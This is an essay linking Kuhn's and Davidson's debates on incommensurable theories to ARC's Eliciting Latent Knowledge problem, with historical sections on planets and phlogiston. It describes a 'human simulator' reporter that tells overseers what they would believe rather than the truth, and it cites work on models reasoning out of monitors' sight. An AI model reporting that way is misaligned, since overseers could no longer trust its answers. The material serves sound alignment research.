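# Incommensurable scientific theories as an analogy for translating machine beliefs into human terms

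## Why a model's beliefs might need translating

Philosophers of science call two theories incommensurable when no single language can fully state both. The term came into wide use after 1962, when the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that a scientific revolution changes what words mean as well as what people believe. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about how much of an old theory can be translated into the vocabulary of its successor. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, face a similar question. A trained model may represent the world more accurately than its makers do, and with different concepts. To understand what the model has learned, its makers need a translation into words they already understand, which may not always be possible. Past changes of theory may provide evidence about this, because records of both vocabularies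 survive and historians can check what carried over.

The alignment version of the question can be traced to December 2021, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published a report on how to get a model to tell people things that its ordinary output leaves out. The report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), gave the problem its name, which researchers shorten to ELK. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the research group EleutherAI, credits ARC with identifying the problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu give much of the credit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers had long been interested in "ontology identification", the task of matching an AI's model of the world to a human's.

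### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates it because it has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well. The core of the system is a predictor, a model trained to take the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predict the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for action sequences whose footage they would rate highly.

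People are rating footage, which can look fine even when the diamond is gone. Some complicated sequence of actions might leave a fake on the pedestal. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the story with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Extra cameras help until some plan fools all of them, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

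Yet the predictor probably contains the missing fact. Suppose the robber puts up a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A predictor that forecasts the rip correctly must somehow represent the screen and what lies behind it. Here, a model "knows" or "believes" something if, roughly, part of its internal computation tracks a fact in the world and its predictions are good because of that part. ARC doesn't define this formally and relies on examples where few people would dispute whether the model knows something.

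### Why training cannot tell an honest reporter from a flattering one

To learn a predictor's beliefs, ARC proposes adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer human questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter by labeling cases in which they are sure of the answer. For instance, a weak AI might operate the vault, so that any tampering is crude and easy to spot. The hope is that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

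To examine that hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. Real models are messier, as they admit. But a training method meant to work for any model has to work for this one too, and it might produce either of these reporters:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out, maps it onto the variables in the human's net, and answers from those.
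- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer, right or wrong.

Their answers to the question about the pedestal might run as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
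| The thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The thief clumsily covers the lens and takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | No | No | Yes |
| A plan beyond human understanding leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

More examples of the same sort do not help. The human simulator's answer, *h(v)*, depends on the footage and actions, *v*, while the direct translator's answer, *t(z)*, depends on the predictor's internal state, *z*. The training set contains only cases in which a person can see the truth, so *h(v)* and *t(z)* always match the label. Both reporters therefore make zero errors, and the data give gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, no signal favouring either one. If a labeller gets a case wrong, the label equals *h(v)* and differs from *t(z)*, so training favours the human simulator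 and penalises the honest answer.

Better labels help up to a point. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result herself. Of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, she exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now fails, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, passes every test the operator can set. It fails only when an attack depends on something outside human concepts, such as a physical effect in transistors that nobody understands.

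### Translating a location

In ARC's example of a case where translation plainly works, the human's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every position (*x*, *y*, *z*), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond, then checks which of the human's options includes the position where it found it.

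If the predictor is unsure, the translator can carry the uncertainty across. Assuming that there is one diamond and that it occupies one position, the rule for the vault is

P(inside the SmartVault) = Σ P(diamond at (*x*, *y*, *z*)), summed over all positions inside the vault.

The pack takes slightly more work because it moves, so the translator must find it before saying whether the diamond is inside. This is still translation in the strict sense, because it replaces each statement with another that is true in the same circumstances. It loses detail, since nobody could recover the coordinates from "inside the SmartVault", but that is acceptable for a reporter, which only has to translate into human terms.

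The example is easy because the two nets have so much in common. Both represent objects in three-dimensional space, and both have the concept of a diamond.

### When the concepts do not line up

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person, theory or model uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's ontology differs from a human's and there is no obvious way to match the concepts in one to those in the other. ARC's central example is a deep change in physics. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while an AI represents only atoms and empty space, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI's variables describe vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful, though they doubt that real mismatches will look much like it. They also imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles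 of sociology, with no variable for what an individual wants or believes.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" raises the problem while considering a way around human ignorance. If people lack the concepts to label the hard cases, perhaps a search could find the change to the human's own net that gives the best predictions, and people could adopt it. In the worst case, though, the best net has no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the footage very well but still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything. A footnote adds that the variables might survive while their meaning changes, which is just as bad, and worse if nobody notices. Historians of science know both patterns, since some scientific terms disappear and others stay in use with a changed meaning.

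A mismatch also weakens what may be the most natural fix, which is to penalise complexity during training. A direct translator needs something like a dictionary, whereas a human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, so the penalty should favour the translator as long as its dictionary is short. But each entry grows as more layers separate the two ontologies, for example from rigid bodies to molecules to atoms to fields. The human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human. Past some point the dictionary is the more complex of the two, and the penalty favours the simulator instead. ARC concedes that the physics in this example is unrealistic and that the layers could not multiply forever, but thinks it is already plausible that translating the internal workings of existing neural networks would be complex.

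### What a word picks out and what people believe about it

Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise account of what would make a dictionary entry correct. Their rough idea is that the predictor's variables and the human's both correspond to reality, so a correct translation goes from the predictor to the world and then from the world to the human.

That route relies on reference, meaning what a word picks out in the world rather than what its users believe about it. A child who thinks the sun is as big as a dinner plate is still talking about the sun, and an astronomer can answer the child's questions without sharing the belief. "Diamond" can work the same way. A person could tell a predictor that describes the world in terms of quarks that a diamond is some configuration of quarks, they don't know which, but it is rare, hard and sparkly and is found in the earth's mantle. In ARC's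 view, a few such facts are enough to single diamonds out. After that, the answer to any further question depends on what diamonds are actually like, even if people have false beliefs about it.

The approach can handle some ontologies fairly unlike ours. An AI might describe a room as constantly changing fields, with no variable for a chair. It should still answer yes when asked whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago, provided nobody has touched it. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, the claim "it's the same chair and nothing has happened to it" is false, whatever the underlying physics.

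Miasma is a harder case. Suppose that people blame flu on miasma, the bad air of pre-germ medicine, while the AI's model contains viruses. Ten guests catch flu at a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma. If the word refers to whatever actually causes outbreaks of this kind, the answer is yes, and people were wrong only about its nature. If miasma has to be bad air, the answer is no. Christiano and colleagues lean towards yes, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word to explain. But if someone had poisoned the guests, they would want the answer to be no, even though people might well blame miasma again. A human simulator would say yes in both cases, while a direct translator that tracked reference would say yes for the virus and no for the poison.

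They would not accept miasma as a fair test of a proposed solution, however, because the human idea is too loose to support unambiguous statements. They restrict their project to questions whose answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened, as with the diamond. This restriction matters a good deal for the analogy with science, since the terms that scientific revolutions change tend to be more like "miasma" than like "diamond".

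### Work on the problem since 2021

ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either on solving the problem or on explaining why it is difficult. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

No solution has followed, and ARC's own work has moved away from the original question. In follow-up posts, ARC described a search for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output, which could in principle distinguish footage of a real diamond from faked footage. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, found ELK sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models. It also described a newer agenda, which tries to estimate how a network will behave from its weights, without relying on samples of its output. In a personal overview published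 by ARC in 2026, the researcher Mike Winer wrote that nobody had yet turned the idea of checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the idea had mostly been set aside for now. According to *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is running ARC again, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. Those goals concern explaining neural networks in general, so the figure is not an estimate for ELK alone.

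Many current models, unlike the SmartVault's predictor, write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not be enough to learn what they believe. The UK AI Security Institute found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. Written reasoning is also subject to a doubt from the 2021 report, that a language model's words may only predict what a person would say rather than express what the model has worked out.

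Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether honesty learned on easy questions carries over to hard ones in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some of their methods prompted the model to judge whether statements were true. Others trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, either on easy labelled statements or without labels. On a set of political claims, most methods detected the claim's political leaning instead of its truth, even though the prompt asked for truth. Several gave answers that were at least as confident on contested political opinions as on school mathematics. No method did well across all the difficulties tested. Every statement was in ordinary human vocabulary, so the tests did not cover the further problem of a model whose concepts have no human names.

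## What incommensurability means and whether untranslatable theories can exist

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into each. The side and the diagonal of a square have no such unit. If they had one, the diagonal divided by the side would equal a fraction *p*/*q* in lowest terms, and Pythagoras's theorem would give *p*² = 2*q*². Then *p* would be even, say 2*r*, so *q*² = 2*r*² and *q* would be even too. But *p* and *q* can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms. The two lengths are still comparable. The diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side, and this ratio can be calculated to any number of decimal places.

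Incommensurable theories lack a common measure in the sense that they lack a common language. Kuhn explained in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that some statements of an older theory have no equivalent in any language adequate for the newer one, and vice versa. If an AI's model of the world were incommensurable with ours in this way, even a perfectly honest reporter would sometimes be unable to express the AI's beliefs in human language.

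### Two claims from 1962

Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both introduced the term "incommensurability" in print in 1962. Kuhn (1983) recalled in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that both came to it through trouble interpreting scientific texts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn was a graduate student in the 1940s when he read passages on physics by Aristotle that he could not believe so able a man had written. They made sense once he saw that the Greek word usually translated "motion" covers growth, change of quality and coming into existence as well as change of place.

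In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "incommensurable" for several changes at once. A revolution changes a science's concepts, the problems it has to solve, and what counts as solving them. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it did not explain how bodies attract each other, as followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any mechanics to do. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating that question as legitimate, until general relativity answered it. Kuhn added that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution work in different worlds, but admitted that he could not explain this further.

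Feyerabend's claim was narrower but stronger. It covered only concepts, and only those of very general theories that their users take to describe reality. On his account, two such theories are incommensurable when they are "deductively disjoint", meaning that neither can be derived from the other and no prediction derived from one can agree with or contradict a prediction derived from the other. He thought this followed from the way theories give words their meaning. Suppose that an Aristotelian and a Newtonian both predict that a ball will fall. The Aristotelian means that its impetus will push it down towards its natural place, while the Newtonian means that gravity will pull it towards the earth's centre of mass. They are making different claims with the same sentence, so they would not have contradicted each other even if one of them had predicted that the ball would not fall.

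That last step is hard to accept, because two people can settle a bet about the ball by watching it, even if they disagree about what moves it. Feyerabend still thought experiments could help us choose between such theories. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, which people had observed long before they understood it. Einstein used the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, to predict the statistics of the jitter, and Jean Perrin confirmed his predictions. The older thermodynamics could not explain the jitter. In Feyerabend's view, its supporters could never have discovered that the jitter was evidence against their theory without the kinetic theory, because only the kinetic theory showed what the jitter was.

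Kuhn later said that he had used the word "incommensurability" more broadly than Feyerabend, but that Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims for it. Both held that words such as "force" or "element" often change meaning when the theory around them changes, and that nobody can then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

### A few words at a time

Critics took Kuhn to mean that rival scientists cannot understand each other or choose rationally between their theories, and he spent much of the next three decades narrowing his claim. Commentators now separate two theses that he had run together. *Methodological incommensurability* is the lack of fixed rules for weighing one theory against another. Scientists all value accuracy, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but they can reasonably weigh these differently and so reach different verdicts. *Taxonomic incommensurability*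 is the failure of translation that results when two theories sort the same things into kinds that cut across each other. Kuhn's later work focused on taxonomic incommensurability, and only this thesis bears directly on whether a reporter can put a model's beliefs into human words.

In the 1983 paper, Kuhn made the thesis explicitly local. Most of the terms that two theories share work the same way in both. Translation problems arise only for a small group of terms, usually defined through one another, and for the sentences that contain them. Kuhn remarked that this claim was more modest than most of his critics had supposed. *Interpretación, traducción y comunicación, variedades de la inconmensurabilidad* (Melogno, 2020), a Spanish-language study of the debate, quotes the passage.

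The terms come in groups because people learn them in groups. Nobody can master "liquid" without also learning "solid" and "gas", since part of knowing what counts as a liquid is knowing what does not. In other groups, the terms are connected by laws. Kuhn's favourite example was Newton's "force", "mass" and "weight", which students learn along with the laws that relate them. When a scientific revolution changes the meaning of one term in a group, the meanings of the others usually change too.

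Kuhn said the thesis had been local from the start, but Howard Sankey, a philosopher who has written on incommensurability for decades, finds no clear sign of this in the 1962 book. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, sides with Kuhn, arguing that the book's historical examples make no sense if everything changes meaning at once. Kuhn's later view is clear enough. The *Editor's Introduction* to his posthumous *Last Writings* describes incommensurability, as he finally understood it, as "ubiquitous but local".

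A local failure of translation can be quite ordinary. In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), Kuhn borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons, the English sentence "the cat sat on the mat". A French speaker can correctly describe any particular cat on any particular mat, using *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette* as the case requires. But no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the English one, because the two languages divide up floor coverings differently. By the strict standard of translation, the English sentence therefore has no French equivalent. This is encouraging for a reporter that has to describe what happened in one vault on one night, because the losses fall mainly on general statements, such as scientific laws, which have to hold across many cases.

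### Why Ptolemy's lexicon has no room for "planets orbit the sun"

French could borrow the word "mat" without much upset because floor coverings do not obey laws of nature. Kuhn thought that scientific vocabulary resists such borrowing because of what he called the *no-overlap principle*. Under this principle, two kind terms (words that sort things into kinds, such as "dog", "gold" or "planet") may not apply to any of the same things unless one kind contains the other. "Dog" and "animal" can apply to the same creature because all dogs are animals, but "dog" and "cat" cannot. When naturalists encountered the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, they could not place it in two existing kinds that were supposed to exclude each other, so they had to revise part of their classification.

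Kuhn's astronomical example compares Ptolemy's earth-centred system with Copernicus's sun-centred one. Both sides used the word "planet", but for groups of celestial bodies that only partly overlapped.

| Body | A planet for Ptolemy's followers? | A planet for Copernicus's followers? |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Yes | No |
| Moon | Yes | No |
| Earth | No | Yes |
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Yes | Yes |

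Suppose a follower of Ptolemy wants to record, in his own language, the Copernican claim that planets orbit the sun. He does not have to believe the claim to record it.

1. He can use his own word "planet". The sentence then implies that the sun orbits itself and that the moon orbits the sun as a planet in its own right, and it leaves out the earth. Copernicus claimed none of this.
2. He can coin a new kind term, say "planet-C", for the Copernican group. But five bodies are now both planets and planets-C. Neither group contains the other, because the sun and moon belong only to the old one and the earth only to the new. The coinage breaks the no-overlap principle.
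3. He can ignore the principle and keep both words. The trouble is that a kind term brings expectations with it. A planet, in his language, is the sort of thing that travels around the earth, and a planet-C is the sort of thing that travels around the sun. Mars is both, so he has to expect two incompatible things of it.
4. He can remove the conflict by giving up the old expectation. Then "planet" no longer names a kind in his astronomy, the sun and the moon each need a new category, and the earth has to join Mars in one. He has replaced his lexicon with the Copernican one instead of adding to it.

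Proper names can convey part of the Copernican claim that planets travel around the sun, but not its generality. Ptolemy's followers could understand and reject the sentence "Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the sun". Kuhn more or less grants this, since he accepted that the names of individual bodies carry over from one system to the other. But after William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 and astronomers decided that it was a planet, the Copernican statement covered it too, while the list did not. Defining planets-C as "whatever bodies travel around the sun" does not help, because "planets-C travel around the sun" is then true by definition and gives no information about the sky. To understand the general claim, a Ptolemaic astronomer needs the idea that the earth and Mars are the same sort of thing, but his taxonomy puts them in different sorts.

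The principle looks too strong as a rule for all vocabulary. Kuhn meant it to cover social kinds as well as natural ones, but "pet" and "cat" overlap without either containing the other, and nobody gets confused. The argument about planets still holds because it depends on step 3, where the two words carry conflicting expectations about the same body, as "pet" and "cat" do not. So it is safer to read the principle as a warning about kind terms that come with rival laws.

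Kuhn thought the two astronomies could still be compared. Both produced tables of where Mars would stand among the stars on a given night, and an observer could check either set without taking a view on what "planet" means. He thought the terms that keep their meaning across a revolution are enough for discussing the differences and for much of the comparison that matters when scientists choose. He rejected the narrower idea that scientists choose by writing out both theories in one language and checking them side by side against the same observations. In passages that McDowell quotes from the *Last Writings*, Kuhn maintains that scientists still have good reasons, based fundamentally on observation, for dropping one theory and keeping the other.

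### Davidson's argument that wholly untranslatable languages make no sense

The best-known attack on the idea of incommensurability came from Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language. He argued against conceptual relativism, the view that people can have different systems of concepts with no way of translating between them, and he counted Kuhn and Feyerabend among its sources. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) first considers total failure of translation, where no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other.

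1. If people have different conceptual schemes, their languages do not translate into each other. A completely alien scheme would therefore be a language of which we could translate next to nothing.
2. To make sense of that, we need some way to tell that a thing is a language without translating it. Usually we recognise speech because we can say what the speaker believes and intends. With beliefs of any complexity, it seems unlikely that we could do so without translating the speaker's words.
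3. Perhaps a scheme is whatever *organises* reality or experience. But people can only organise something that has parts. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled by an instruction to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. If the alien scheme arranges things that we can also pick out, we share a good deal with its users, and translation can begin there.
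4. Perhaps a scheme is whatever *fits* or predicts experience. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true and that we cannot translate.
5. We do not understand truth, as it applies to a language, apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required any theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a result like this one: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that result is a translation of the German.
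6. So we have no way to make sense of a thing that is a language and is also wholly untranslatable for us.

Davidson also considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. We would have only our own translation of what the Saturnian told us, and the more puzzling the report was, the more reason we would have to doubt our translation.

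The weakest part of Davidson's argument is the move from step 5 to step 6. Tarski's requirement describes what a theory of truth looks like for a language we can already translate. It does not follow that sentences we cannot translate are neither true nor false. At most, Davidson has shown that we could never recognize a wholly alien language as a language, which does not prove that none could exist. Still, the claim that one exists is of little use to a historian if nobody could ever have reason to believe it.

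Davidson treats partial failure, where some sentences translate and others do not, more briefly and with a different argument. He asks how anyone interprets a speaker from scratch. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker holds true, but this depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "handsome yawl". (The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands.) Your friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if the light and your friend's eyesight are good, it is more likely that your friend sees the boat correctly and uses the word "yawl" differently from you. People decide such cases all the time by choosing the combination of meaning and belief that makes the speaker more sensible overall.

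An interpreter of a foreign speaker can begin only by assuming that most of what the speaker holds true is true. Davidson thinks this assumption, called the principle of charity, is not optional, because without it the interpreter has no starting point for working out anything else. The interpreter can still find mistakes and disagreements, but only against a background of agreement. When a sentence doesn't fit, the interpreter can conclude either that the speaker has a different concept or that the speaker has the same concept and a different belief. Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force the choice. So a partial failure of translation can't establish that two people have different conceptual schemes, and for the same reason nothing can establish that everyone shares one.

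Davidson also made a simpler objection, which Kuhn's critics repeated for years. "Kuhn is brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", he wrote, and Kuhn does so in modern English. The philosopher Hilary Putnam was harsher in 1981, arguing that it was incoherent to declare Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

### Learning a language without being able to translate it

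In a 1969 postscript to his book, Kuhn advised scientists who found themselves talking past each other to recognise that they belonged to different language communities and to become translators. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, traces how he came to hold nearly the opposite view. By the 1980s, he saw failure of translation as the mark of incommensurability and proposed a different remedy.

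In his 1983 paper, Kuhn separates two activities that he accused his critics of confusing. In strict translation, the translator uses a language that existed before the work began, and replaces words and phrases in one language with words and phrases in the other without changing the meaning of anything in either. *Dubbing and Redubbing* sets a more exact standard, under which translation would be almost mechanical, following a manual that lists, for each context, which strings of words may replace which without turning a true statement into a false one. The other activity, which Kuhn called interpretation, is learning the foreign language, as a child or an anthropologist does. Kuhn agreed that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can come to understand anything people can say in another. But someone who has learned both languages may still be unable to translate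 between them.

This gives Kuhn an answer to the charge of incoherence. A historian who spends a page explaining what Aristotle's word for "motion" covered has taught the reader a Greek word, and the reader can then follow Aristotle's sentences that use it. In a footnote, Kuhn answers the objection that the page is itself a long translation. He says such descriptions do not supply a string of words equivalent to the statements they help to explain, and nobody could substitute the page for the word in Aristotle's text. The descriptions let students picture the situations to which the new word applies, so that they can apply it to others. That seems right about how people learn words.

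Bilinguals, who know both lexicons, have to remember at every moment which community they are talking to, since a word from the wrong lexicon creates the wrong expectations. They can add the foreign terms to their native vocabulary, but must keep them separate and use them only for special purposes, as historians do. Kuhn compares these terms to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, yet nobody predicts that emeralds dug up after that date will be blue. People use "green" to make predictions and keep "grue" for discussions in philosophy. Kuhn admits that the comparison is imperfect, since anyone can translate between "grue" and "green" with a simple rule.

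A bilingual of this kind is in much the same position as the people Christiano and colleagues imagined, who adopt an AI's better model of the world and then cannot say in the old words whether anyone stole the diamond. For Kuhn this position is normal, and historians cope with it by teaching their readers the missing words, which the readers have to make some effort to learn.

### Too many translations, or none

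Kuhn developed the distinction partly against Willard Van Orman Quine, whose *Word and Object* (1960) had given philosophers their standard picture of translation from scratch. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs by. The linguist may translate this as "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit as well if the linguist adjusted other entries in the translation manual, such as the phrase for "is the same as". Quine concluded that many conflicting manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

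Quine's problem is more radical than ARC's because his translation manuals never differ on anything observable, whereas ARC's two reporters give different answers about the perfect fake, and one of them is wrong.

Quine argued that there are infinitely many acceptable translations, but Kuhn thought that most or all of his arguments equally supported the opposite conclusion, that there are "often none at all". In Kuhn's view, the arguments require giving up either the traditional notion of meaning, as Quine did, or the assumption that whatever one language can express, any other can too. Kuhn said that Quine never seriously considered the second option because he took the assumption for granted. Kuhn also thought that Quine's linguist is really a language learner. Success would make the linguist bilingual, but not necessarily able to write a translation manual.

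Much of the disagreement is about what a translation has to preserve. Many translation manuals may be acceptable if a translation only has to refer to the same things, but there may be none if it must also preserve how the original language groups things and the expectations that go with that grouping. Kuhn complained that both Quine and Philip Kitcher, who had proposed a way of translating old texts about phlogiston, treated sameness of reference as the only test. He thought that translating old science is closer to translating literature than people suppose. The translator repeatedly finds sentences with several possible renderings, none of which captures the original completely, and has to decide each time which aspects matter most.

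### What survives on each side

Davidson argues successfully against total failure of translation, but Kuhn's later thesis requires only local failure. Davidson concedes this possibility in the same argument, writing that we can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough for the successful translation around them to make them intelligible. The word "planet" is an example, because "Mars", "the sun" and "travels around" can still be translated.

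Kuhn and Davidson still disagree about Davidson's claim that nothing forces us to call a local failure of translation a difference of concepts when we could call it a difference of belief. Davidson's own example supports Kuhn here. Ancient astronomers counted the sun as a planet, but they kept careful records and knew where the sun was. Like the companion with good eyesight who says "yawl", they were more likely using a word differently than making a blunder. The principle of charity therefore favours a difference of meaning over the reading that they had our concept of a planet and were wrong about the sun. Davidson could accept this for planets and still plausibly hold that no general rule settles every case, but a particular case can be clear without such a rule.

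Modern English can pick out Ptolemy's planets by describing them as the bodies that wander, year after year, against the fixed stars. If reference were the only test, this description would count as a translation. But it loses the belief that these bodies form a natural group that obeys common laws, and Kuhn would say that this belief was part of the old word's meaning. The loss matters for some questions but not for others, such as "which planet is in Leo tonight?"

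Sankey has similarly argued that reference defeats the whole incommensurability thesis. As McDowell reports the argument, rival theories can agree or disagree about the same entities even if they describe them differently, because what a word refers to need not depend on how people describe it. This draws on the causal theory of reference, which holds that a word refers to the samples to which people first applied it and to whatever else is of the same kind. McDowell points out that Kuhn admired the theory and objected only to its scope. It works well for "gold", because people everywhere could recognise the metal and the word has picked out nearly the same samples throughout history. It works less well for "water". For a chemist in 1750, water had to be liquid, and ice was another substance. "H₂O" covers ice and steam as well, so it does not pick out what that chemist called water.

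"Liquid H₂O" refers to what "water" referred to in 1750, apart from marginal cases, as Kuhn says. Someone with modern chemistry could therefore tell a chemist of 1750, correctly and without explanation, whether a flask contained water. Telling him whether water becomes a different substance when it boils would be much harder. In his lexicon, a liquid that turns to vapour has changed its chemical kind, while in ours it has changed only its state. Answering "yes" would endorse a chemistry that is wrong, and he could not make sense of "no" until he had learned a new way of sorting substances. So sharing a reference is enough for some questions and not for others, even when they contain the same word. ARC's diamond looks more like gold than like water in this respect, which may be one reason the example seems so tractable.

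The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has argued that Kuhn never had a good argument for incommensurability between successive paradigms. Patton answers in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice* that Kuhn was mainly trying to explain how scientists work and how training initiates them into a tradition. That is a fair reading of Kuhn's early book, but his later claims about meaning still need support, as he recognized. According to the *Editor's Introduction*, he decided in the 1980s that his philosophy needed a general theory of meaning, and he planned a nine-chapter book to provide one. He died in 1996 with five chapters drafted and a sixth unfinished, and he never wrote the part that was to explain how people understand each other despite incommensurability.

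Davidson's argument also applies only to speakers, a limit that matters more for machines than for historians. It rules out evidence for a wholly alien *language*, on the ground that we recognise language by interpreting it. But people already have evidence that a predictor tracks facts about the world before they have interpreted anything inside it, because its forecasts come true. Davidson would reply that successful forecasts do not show that the predictor has beliefs, let alone which ones. He may be right, but engineers would still want to know what it had learned. Kuhn's notion extends to such a case more easily. In *The Road Since Structure* he suggests that he should speak of concepts instead of words, and that animals have taxonomies of this sort without having language. In *Dubbing and Redubbing* he adds that it makes no difference how a lexicon was acquired, even if a neurosurgeon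 implanted it.

Recent commentators have mostly kept Kuhn's distinction between translating and learning but softened the conclusion he drew from it. Melogno adds communication as a third process, independent of the other two, which lets proponents of rival theories discuss a good deal in the terms they share even if neither side has translated or learned the rest. Kindi goes further and denies that translation ever consisted of carrying across a common core of meaning, though she accepts that incommensurable theories have no such core. On her view, translation is a problem to solve afresh each time, like finding a joke in one language that serves the same purpose as a joke in another, and a good translator can often solve it even though no manual exists.

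Kindi means something different by "translation" than Kuhn did, and she would probably say the change was needed. Her version is closer to what a reporter has to do, since a person asking about the diamond wants a good answer to that question and doesn't need a manual that covers every sentence. But on her account, the translator must be fluent in both languages and take responsibility for the choices made. The person asking knows only one of the languages, so cannot check those choices without learning the other.

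## Phlogiston, caloric and the ether after their theories were abandoned

The word "planet" outlived Ptolemy's astronomy, though its meaning changed. Other words disappear with their theories. Nobody now explains fire by phlogiston, heat by caloric or light by the ether, although each was once the central term of a successful theory. If such a word referred to something real, people today can still say true things about it, but if it referred to nothing, it is unclear how a translator should replace the word. Philosophers disagree about whether each of the three words referred to anything, partly because the theories got so much right.

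### What the three theories explained

The German chemist Georg Stahl developed phlogiston theory early in the eighteenth century. According to the theory, metals and all combustible materials contain a substance called phlogiston, which combustible materials give off when they burn. In this account, a metal heated in air also loses its phlogiston and crumbles into a powder, its calx, in a process called calcination. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is supposedly rich in phlogiston, restores the phlogiston and turns the calx back into metal. Chemists now call the calx an oxide and this last step reduction. The theory was right that burning and calcination are the same kind of process and that reduction reverses it, but the burning material or heated metal combines with oxygen rather than giving off phlogiston.

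Phlogiston theory also made predictions. In 1783 the English chemist Joseph Priestley believed that "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, was phlogiston, so a calx heated in it should absorb the gas and turn to metal. He put lead calx in a vessel of inflammable air standing over water, heated it with a large burning lens, and got lead. In a passage quoted in Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, he wrote that he had no doubt that "the calx was actually imbibing something from the air".

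Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist behind the rival oxygen theory, argued instead that the calx had lost oxygen, which had joined the hydrogen to make water. Priestley had not noticed this water because he was working over water, but when he repeated the experiment over mercury, water appeared. Phlogiston theory also made it hard to explain why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. A few chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, but others accepted that something from the air joins the metal as the phlogiston leaves.

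Henry Cavendish worked out the best version of that compromise in 1784. He took inflammable air to be water with phlogiston added, and "dephlogisticated air", our oxygen, to be water with phlogiston removed. For any body X,

X + dephlogisticated air = X + (water − phlogiston) = (X − phlogiston) + water.

Wherever Lavoisier said that a body gains oxygen, Cavendish could say that it loses phlogiston and gains water. Cavendish remarked that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which opinion was truer, and he kept the phlogiston theory.

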